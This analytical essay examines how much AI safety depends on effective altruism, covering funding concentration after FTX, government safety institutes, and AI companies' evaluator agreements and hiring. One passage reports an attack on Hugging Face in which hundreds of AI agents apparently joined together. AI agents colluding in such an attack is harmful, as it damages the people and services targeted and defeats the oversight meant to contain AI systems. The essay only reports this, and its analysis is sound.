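The table can't prove that the field shrank, because multi-year grants distort annual totals and Coefficient's own figure for 2024 is more than twice the one in the table. Still, the table shows no sign that other donors quickly replaced the FTX money.

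### What lasting damage there was

The field as a whole survived. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in its review of 2023 that the collapse had left "a sizable funding gap" in the areas it funds, but by 2025 it was committing more to AI safety each year than all three funders in the table had given in 2022. It is hard to tell how many projects ended for good, because abandoned projects leave few records and nobody seems to have systematically followed up with the fund's grantees.

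Later funding shortages are weak evidence that the field was damaged. The EA Forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* named several training programmes that could use more money, but so could most charities. It also mentioned new donors, such as Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund.

Grantees also lost an alternative to Open Philanthropy. In a discussion below the resignation letter, someone from Lightcone, a rationalist organisation, said he had preferred FTX money partly because he expected it to leave Lightcone freer to pursue its own aims.

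The same person wrote that he had warned many colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, although he had not expected fraud on this scale. Meanwhile, others in EA were publicly promoting Bankman-Fried. So the warning had not reached everyone who needed it, despite the community's close personal ties, and those who had doubted him still belonged to a movement the public associated with him.

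### Counting funders and counting fortunes

The effective number of funders measures how concentrated a field's income is. It is one divided by the sum of the squared funding shares. If four funders supply 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the income, the effective number is 1 ÷ (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 2.4. If five funders supply equal shares, it is 5.

By this measure, the three funders in the table counted as 2.0 effective funders in 2022. Without the Future Fund, the other two would have counted as only 1.2, because Open Philanthropy was much larger than SFF. On the philanthropic figures used earlier to measure dependence on money, the number of effective funders was 1.8 in 2025 and should rise to about 2.8 in 2026, if all of Moskovitz's money is counted as Coefficient's. Including the British and American government institutes raises these numbers to 2.4 and 3.1.

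A higher effective number of funders doesn't always mean less risk, because it doesn't reflect where the funders' money comes from. Suppose that four of the five equal funders hold their wealth in one AI company's shares, and that they halve their giving when the share price halves. They supplied 80% of the field's income, so the field loses 40%. The field with 2.4 effective funders would lose 10% if only its 20% funder owned the shares. Counting the four exposed funders as one leaves two sources that supply 80% and 20% of the income, or 1.5 effective sources of wealth.

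The same calculation works for the 2026 forecast. If AI companies' shares lost half their value, the OpenAI Foundation might halve its expected $250 million. Good Ventures probably holds 20% to 45% of its assets in Anthropic, so it would lose roughly 10% to 22% of its wealth. If Coefficient cut its expected $1 billion by the same percentage, the field would lose between $225 million and $350 million in all, or 12% to 19% of its expected philanthropic income.

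The real loss could be greater, because other donors also own AI shares and different investments often fall together. According to Berger, the 2022 stock market decline cost Open Philanthropy almost half of its available assets. FTX collapsed the same year, so Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had much less money when FTX's grantees lost their funding and needed help.

But a foundation doesn't have to cut its grants as soon as its assets fall. Karnofsky calculated that a fund earning 5% a year after inflation could spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years. If the fund lost half its capital on the first day and kept spending the same amount, it would still last almost eight years. Open Philanthropy's grants for all causes rose from about $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022 even as its assets fell, though it gave GiveWell's charities $150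 million less than it had planned.

### Government institutes

Governments can raise far more money than any donor, but so far they have spent little on AI safety. The American centre's $10 million a year is 1% of what Coefficient expects to spend in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models, but credited the American centre with none.

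Government support usually comes with political control, which a new administration can use quickly, as happened with the American centre. In February 2025, safety advocates feared that the centre would lose many of its staff (Fortune, 2025). The administration removed the word "safety" from the centre's name that June. A month later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, complained that the previous administration had "hijacked" the centre's parent agency to test models for existential risks. He wanted the agency to concentrate on technical standards (FedScoop, *Kratsios: NIST needs 'to go back to basics'*, 2025).

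The White House took more direct control of the centre in 2026. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out a new executive order (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (The Next Web, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

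In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) added on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two anonymous former officials.

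Critics told AP that the arrangement could lead officials to change or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the White House has already removed a director and stopped the centre's reports, which few private funders could do to a grantee.

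Government money would not end the field's dependence on people with EA ties either. Transformer names Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee and Open Philanthropy adviser, as the centre's head of AI safety. If the administration refused to employ anyone with similar ties, the centre would have to replace some of its most experienced staff.

### AI companies

AI companies' spending on safety is unknown, but they could easily afford to replace every EA grant. Evaluators already depend on the companies for access to unreleased models.

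On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Under the terms described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

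Employees may also be wary of talking to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But if other employees believe Balesni and Korbak, they may tell evaluators less.

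Companies can weaken independent research by hiring the people who do it. In Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 newsletter, Celia Ford lists several recent hires. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left universities for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute. The philosophers Henry Shevlin and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also joined Google DeepMind. Kasirzadeh co-wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, the review of academic safety papers discussed earlier. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, went to OpenAI.

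AI companies offer researchers pay that is hard to refuse and access to systems that outsiders can't study. Median salaries for US professors of economics, philosophy and political science range from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Ford worries that experts who take these jobs will gradually come to think like their employers.

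She concedes that academics have bad incentives too, and that staff at AI companies are still surprisingly open in criticising their employers. Six names are too few to show how large the loss is, and a good economist might do more to reduce risk inside a company than outside it. But nonprofits and universities lose the expert either way, and new grants don't quickly produce a replacement. Replacing EA money with company money could therefore leave fewer people free to criticise the companies, even if the number of researchers grew.

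### Donors with AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new source of money that doesn't come from EA donors. Its programme on AI risks covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme's team. A group that wants to investigate OpenAI would have reason to prefer another funder, even if he never refused a critical proposal.

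Employees who have become rich from AI shares may be less cautious about criticism, particularly after they leave their companies. But they will tend to have the most money to give when AI companies are doing well. If a serious accident caused investors to abandon those companies, demand for safety research might rise just as these donors became poorer.

### General philanthropy and universities

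Foundations without a stake in AI companies or a link to EA would spread the risk better, but they give much less. Schmidt Sciences, for example, expects to give 2% as much as Coefficient in 2026. Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research, and its wider AI programme also supports work to make AI more capable. A foundation like this can easily move its money to another subject, because AI safety is only a small part of its work.

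Universities offer more stability to people with permanent jobs. A professor whose university pays her salary can keep working without a grant, although she may not be able to pay for students or computing. She also has to publish and teach, so she may respond slowly when a company releases a dangerous model.

It is unclear how much safety research universities already fund. The overview's best estimate in 2023 was about $1 million a year from non-EA sources, excluding a one-off government programme, with an upper limit of $64 million. It also cited another estimate that put universities' contribution roughly equal to EA's, because they do so much related work on subjects such as transparency and robustness. The gap between the estimates depends on how much of that work counts as AI safety. EA funders also paid for most of the university groups that specialised in AI safety, so moving a project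 to a university would not necessarily protect it if those funders left.

### The value of a funder who stays

Of the six dimensions, funding matters most for resilience because it can disappear quickly. Within days of the FTX collapse, grantees faced broken funding promises and Open Philanthropy had paused most new grants, whereas a bankruptcy doesn't erase the field's ideas or make all staff with EA ties leave at once. Personnel comes next, because new donors need experienced people to fund. A damaged reputation could be worse than losing either if it drove away several donors at once, though the FTX collapse did not drive away the field's largest funder.

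A committed EA funder is more valuable to the field than its share of the money suggests. In November 2022, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist causes over the coming decades. A donor who cared less about AI risk might have taken the FTX scandal and the falling stock market as reasons to stop giving.

How committed the funders are also has to be weighed against how concentrated the funding is. Suppose one field has a single funder with a 2% chance of leaving each year, and another has five equal funders, each with an independent 10% chance of leaving each year. On average, the first field loses 2% of its funding a year and the second loses 10%. But the first field has an 18% chance of losing all its funding within ten years, while the chance that all five funders leave the second field in the same year is one in 100,000.

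A funder that stays when others leave gains power. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy's decision about how selective to be mattered to almost everyone in the field, including groups that had hoped FTX money would make them freer. Having a funder that stays helps the field survive but makes it less independent under the standard of control, since more organisations couldn't survive without that one funder.

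Pushing Coefficient out to make the field look less dependent on EA would make it more fragile, at least until other donors could replace most of the money. Grantees would be safer if they kept Coefficient's support, saved enough to cover a year's costs and looked for donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI companies.

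## Why observers reach opposite verdicts

Observers can look at the same grants, careers and friendships and reach opposite conclusions about whether AI safety is independent of effective altruism (EA). Sometimes one has a fact wrong, but more often they are judging different things. Comparing six differing verdicts published between 2023 and 2026 shows which disagreements disappear once each author's terms are clear.

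### Verdicts from outside the movement

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published an investigation into the calls to slow down AI that followed the attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that effective altruists had run a "premeditated" effort to win support for a slowdown. In July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the attack in August, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and Dario Amodei then published his essay on slowing the pace. The newspaper traced ties between effective altruism and people involved at each step. For example, Page Hedley, who helps lead one of the two nonprofits that supported the letter, has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and used to work at Longview Philanthropy.

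Many of these ties are real, but some details are wrong or unsupported. The article says Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* names the MIT professor Max Tegmark as a co-founder. The article says over 1,200 AI agents colluded in the attack, but METR found that about 700 of them joined it. It calls the writer Jason Crawford an effective altruist without giving evidence. It also says two members of Congress took donations from Anthropic. American companies can't give directly to congressional candidates, so donations attributed to a company normally come from its employees and its political committee.

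Correcting these details would leave most of the ties in place. The conclusion depends much more on the word "premeditated", and the evidence for it is weak. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation from an X account less than a week old. Three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including one belonging to the general counsel of Encode AI, the other nonprofit behind the letter. Coxon evidently planned his announcement and probably told some people in advance. But the newspaper has no evidence that anyone planned the letter, the report and the resignation as one campaign, or that anyone in EA expected the attack. EA ties also don't explain why Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, since the article reports none for either man.

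In *EA Safety*, the blogger Venkatesh Rao (2026) is also critical but doesn't allege a plot. He groups philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry into one "EA formation". He includes anyone whose way of acting these ideas and methods have shaped, whether or not they claim membership. Rao thinks people in the formation are good at expressing doubt within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. For example, someone may lower their estimated chance of catastrophe from 80% to 60% without asking whether such estimates are a sound way to set priorities. He considers the formation's stated aims mostly good and discloses that he has friends in it. His evidence comes largely from nearly 20 years of knowing these people.

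The economics blogger Noah Smith seems to say the opposite in *Four eras of San Francisco tech culture* (2026). He argues that EA probably has much less influence on the AI safety debate than people think, and that the White House is attacking the wrong group. He says the real targets are the rationalists, who descend from a group of 1990s futurists called the Extropians. EA joined the discussion after they had worked out the basic ideas.

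### Verdicts from inside the movement

People inside EA have argued for years about its connection to AI safety, mostly out of concern for EA itself. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Tom Barnes (2023) drew the two communities as overlapping circles and suggested that they should become distinct fields. He wanted EA to relate to AI safety as it already relates to global health, a cause that existed before EA and does not depend on it. He called this rough speculation, and a commenter asked what the diagrams were based on besides intuition.

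Another commenter showed how far the field is from Barnes's ideal. EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, when the world spent nearly $70 billion on health aid, so EA's share was about 0.6%. The EA donors on the narrow list used earlier gave AI safety about $410 million in 2025. For that to be an equally small share of the field's funding, AI safety would need about $72 billion a year, over 100 times what philanthropy and the two government institutes provided.

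In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, the pseudonymous Mjreard (2025) sees a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. At a retreat for a renamed EA group, the post says, only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, when Mjreard would once have expected about 70%. But the post labels the story as fictionalised, so the numbers can't serve as data, and it gives no count of people leaving. One exception is the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who made a point of saying in *Neel Nanda's quick takes* that he still identifies as an effective altruist and not as "EA adjacent".

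The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP (via Khaleej Times) that the movement is recovering from the FTX scandal, citing attendance at its October 2026 conference in New York. That doesn't refute Mjreard, because EA could attract new members while its AI specialists drift away.

The careers service 80,000 Hours has made AI its focus. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, its web programme director, Arden Koehler (2025), argues that it should still teach EA ideas and encourage people to join the community. She thinks work on AI needs people who can adapt when circumstances change, and a movement that reasons explicitly about right and wrong. EA seems to her closer to this than the rationalists or the professional AI safety community. She gives examples, such as EA's early interest in the welfare of invertebrates, but no figures comparing EA with other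 groups.

### The terms each author uses

| Author | Unit | Dimension | Closest standard | Boundary of EA | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stanford Review | People and groups behind the 2026 calls for a slowdown | Funding, personnel, founding networks | Ties, though it infers control | Anyone with an EA job, donor, forum account or close relationship | Events of July to September 2026, ties since 2014 |
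| Rao | AI safety and part of the AI industry | Ideas, community norms | Origin of people's way of thinking | Includes rationalists and longtermists | 2006 to 2026 |
| Smith | The AI safety debate | Ideas | Origin | Excludes rationalists | 1990s to 2026 |
| Barnes | Two communities | Personnel, community norms | Ties | The EA community, including its work on other causes | Before 2022, 2023 and an ideal future |
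| Mjreard | People and organisations that came from EA | Personnel, ideas, community norms | Ties, shown by the label and by taking part | People who use the label and compare causes | About 2022 to 2025 |
| Koehler | People who want AI to go well | Ideas, community norms | Survival, since she asks what AI work would lose without EA | A moral community distinct from the rationalists | 2025 and the next few years |

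None of the six works mainly by the standard of control. The Stanford Review comes closest, but its evidence consists of ties.

### Which verdicts conflict

Rao and Smith disagree mostly about where to draw EA's boundary. If AI safety's main ideas came from rationalists, Smith counts that against EA's influence, while Rao counts it in favour because he includes rationalists in the EA formation. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* also groups rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists together, as the "REL nexus", purely for convenience.

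A smaller disagreement remains about how much EA contributed to the field. Campos and Schiff partly support each man's view. They trace the field's early concepts to transhumanists and rationalists, as Smith does. But they also describe a shift around 2015 and 2016 towards people with EA ties, who expected AI to improve gradually, thought its safety problems could be solved, and favoured experiments and close work with AI companies. Smith is therefore right about where the first ideas came from but probably understates EA's influence on what the field became.

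Smith and The Stanford Review are easier to reconcile, because the ideas could have come from rationalists even if EA donors paid for the organisations that now promote them.

Rao and Koehler disagree about how people influenced by EA think. Koehler says the movement keeps its methods and goals open to revision, while Rao says it protects its deepest assumptions. EA has changed its causes several times, which supports Koehler, but it made most of those changes by comparing expected benefits, as Rao would predict. A better test would be whether EA has ever adopted a priority that its usual calculations couldn't justify.

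### Leaving the label but not the job

The Stanford Review sees EA throughout AI safety, while Mjreard sees AI safety people abandoning EA. Both could be right about the same researcher. Suppose she called herself an effective altruist in 2021, but by 2025 says only that she works on AI safety. She has the same job at the same nonprofit, which still gets 80% of its budget from EA donors. She still gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and chooses projects by expected value.

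Mjreard, the newspaper and Rao could agree on the facts about her and still disagree about whether she has left effective altruism. Mjreard would say that she has. The newspaper would still count her as part of it because of her employer, funder and old forum account, and Rao would count her because of the way she reasons.

Suppose the nonprofit has 20 staff, 15 of whom called themselves effective altruists in 2021. Ten of those 15 later drop the label. In the second 2025 column, those ten have also left the nonprofit, and people with no EA ties have replaced them.

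| | 2021 | 2025, same staff | 2025, ten replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use the label | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Staff with an EA tie on record | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Budget from EA donors | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A count of labels can't distinguish the two versions of 2025, and a count of ties misses any change in how people who stay identify themselves. A person's count of ties can also never fall, because past ties stay on record. A talk given at an EA conference in 2016 will still count in 2036.

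The researcher's reason for dropping the label matters. She may have changed her mind about EA's principles, or she may have noticed that listeners discount a partisan's opinion, as a commenter on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* describes. People take a Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series less seriously than the same prediction from someone who merely follows baseball. If she dropped the label to avoid being discounted, that isn't evidence that her beliefs changed. Mjreard fears that this motive can eventually lead to a real change of mind, because people who present themselves as neutral for long enough may forget what they originally wanted.

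### How much power informal ties carry

Clear definitions don't settle how much friends and colleagues influence one another. William MacAskill's testimony suggests the influence is considerable. In a 2023 comment that a reader quoted under Barnes's post, he said he had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He worried he would think very differently if he had moved in other circles, and as one of EA's founders he had little to gain by saying so.

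People with the same ties often oppose each other in public. The Stanford Review places Coxon and Anthropic's chief executive in one campaign, although Coxon had just attacked the company. Campos and Schiff describe a community divided over whether Anthropic and OpenAI make AI safer or more dangerous. Its members also disagree about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant sped up the AI race, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety. If the network controlled its members, these disputes would probably not have lasted for years. Informal ties seem more likely to affect people's assumptions, such as whether AI could cause a catastrophe, than their views on what to do about it.

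### Whether coordination shows bad faith

The Stanford Review treats coordination as a sign of hidden motives, though it concedes that the proposed slowdown might reduce the risk. But sincere campaigners coordinate too, just as a whistleblower who wants attention will talk to a newspaper first and ask friends to share the story, whether or not he believes what he says. Messages in which organisers admitted that they didn't believe their own warnings would be better evidence of bad faith, as would money from a concealed source. The Review found Encode AI's donors in the group's public disclosures, which is evidence against concealment.

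Coordination matters because agreement among people who know and trust one another is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. If an open letter, a technical report and a resignation all come from such a group, a reader can give their agreement less weight without thinking that anyone lied.

### Arguments for separating

Separation could bring in people whom EA would never attract. Someone who wants AI regulated because she fears for her job shouldn't need an opinion on other EA causes, such as shrimp welfare. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety may need a broader base to achieve its goals. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One explanation, from Campos and Schiff, is that climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes early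 on as social problems, while the AI risk movement began as a technical project run by an elite.

In a comment on Barnes's post, David Manheim added that AI safety has plenty of room for people who reject cause neutrality, the willingness to work on whichever problem turns out to matter most. David Nash recalled someone at an EA conference in London who only realised after an AI safety fellowship that such events covered the subject. He thought there were probably many people like that.

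If the AI safety field separated from EA, each might also suffer less from the other's scandals. A new name would give limited protection, though. When FTX collapsed, its grantees lost their money whether or not they identified with EA.

MacAskill's reason for favouring independence in 2023 was to protect EA. He feared that AI safety would end up "eating EA", and thought that EA would still be needed if AI progress slowed, if the problem stopped being neglected or if the case for AI safety proved mistaken.

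### Arguments against separating

MacAskill (2025) wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety had become its own field with independent institutions, but that people had gone too far in distancing themselves from EA. He wants the movement to take up neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and the risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup. This conflicts little with his 2023 support for separate institutions, because in 2025 he was defending shared ideas and people.

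One worry is that the field would lose talent. MacAskill reports that people with an EA outlook tend to achieve far more in AI safety than others, and repeats a colleague's list of prominent figures who are at least close to EA, including Beth Barnes of METR, Nanda and Holden Karnofsky. But the list can't establish that pattern, because it leaves out effective altruists who achieved little and outsiders who achieved a lot. EA also recruited much of the field, so many of the field's leaders would have EA ties even if those ties made them no better at their jobs.

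A second worry is that if AI safety were independent of EA, nobody would ask whether it deserves its resources, since few professions conclude that the world needs less of their work. Mjreard suggests that AI safety workers should regularly confront the suffering in factory farming and explain why their projects matter more, because the comparison would expose speculative arguments. But EA could still evaluate AI safety from outside, as GiveWell does for charities it doesn't run, and people whose salaries don't depend on the field may judge it more fairly.

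The third is moral motivation. Koehler says moral communities reward people for doing the right thing even when they could gain money and status by doing otherwise. Those incentives are strong in AI. MacAskill puts starting pay for some technical safety jobs at around $1 million a year, including shares. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo as someone who resisted, giving up a large fraction of his family's wealth to be able to speak freely about AI. But Koehler acknowledges that Sam Bankman-Fried belonged to the same community, so membership doesn't guarantee good conduct. She also doubts that anyone could build a better movement in time.

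Much of this debate is about different kinds of separation. MacAskill suggests that universities have both an AI safety group and an EA group, with some shared events. Students who care only about AI could then avoid EA, while others would still encounter its ideas. This arrangement would keep most of the benefits that each side wants. It would not change how AI safety is funded, which neither side discusses much, although funding is where the field's dependence on EA is easiest to demonstrate.

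### Choosing a favourable measure

Almost everyone in this dispute benefits from a particular answer, and both sides can support theirs with true figures. Eva Roytburg (2025), a journalist at Fortune, reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising Donald Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by EA billionaires. The sum is about right for a decade of giving. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's AI grants at $330 million by 2023, and adding the commitments Open Philanthropy reported for 2024 and 2025 gives roughly $850 million. But a large total sounds more sinister than an annual figure, and neither proves a plot. As a technology investor, Sacks also has reason to want less regulation.

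EA's defenders prefer to compare spending on AI with spending on EA's other causes, as Zachary Robinson did. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million for AI and catastrophic risks in 2025. That was about 41% of its giving to all causes, which shows that EA is about more than AI. But it was also 72% of AI safety philanthropy, so the field relies heavily on one EA funder.

Observers also change whom they count as part of EA depending on the argument they are making. Supporters include people who are merely close to the movement when they want to show what it has achieved, but when those people are attacked, supporters stress that few of them use the label. Critics treat a forum account as membership when someone calls for regulation, but ignore similar ties among their allies.

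The observers also have their own interests. Koehler works for an organisation that grew out of EA. The pseudonymous DataRepublican used *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* to promote a new map of the EA network and ask readers to subscribe. DataRepublican claims that effective altruists want to run both AI development and AI safety, but cites no document in which any of them says so. DataRepublican also says they need only a non-zero chance of extinction to justify acting. That doesn't describe people who think the chance is 10%, since they would have reason to worry without relying on tiny probabilities.

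A reader can test for bias by applying an author's measure to someone the author would rather leave out. Peter Thiel co-founded The Stanford Review in 1987. According to Campos and Schiff, he was also the main donor to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the first investor in DeepMind. The Stanford Review's method would therefore link the newspaper to the origins of AI safety, but that link wouldn't show that Yudkowsky controls its reporting. Similarly, EA supporters who count Beth Barnes among the movement's successes should also count her when judging how close METR is to EA.
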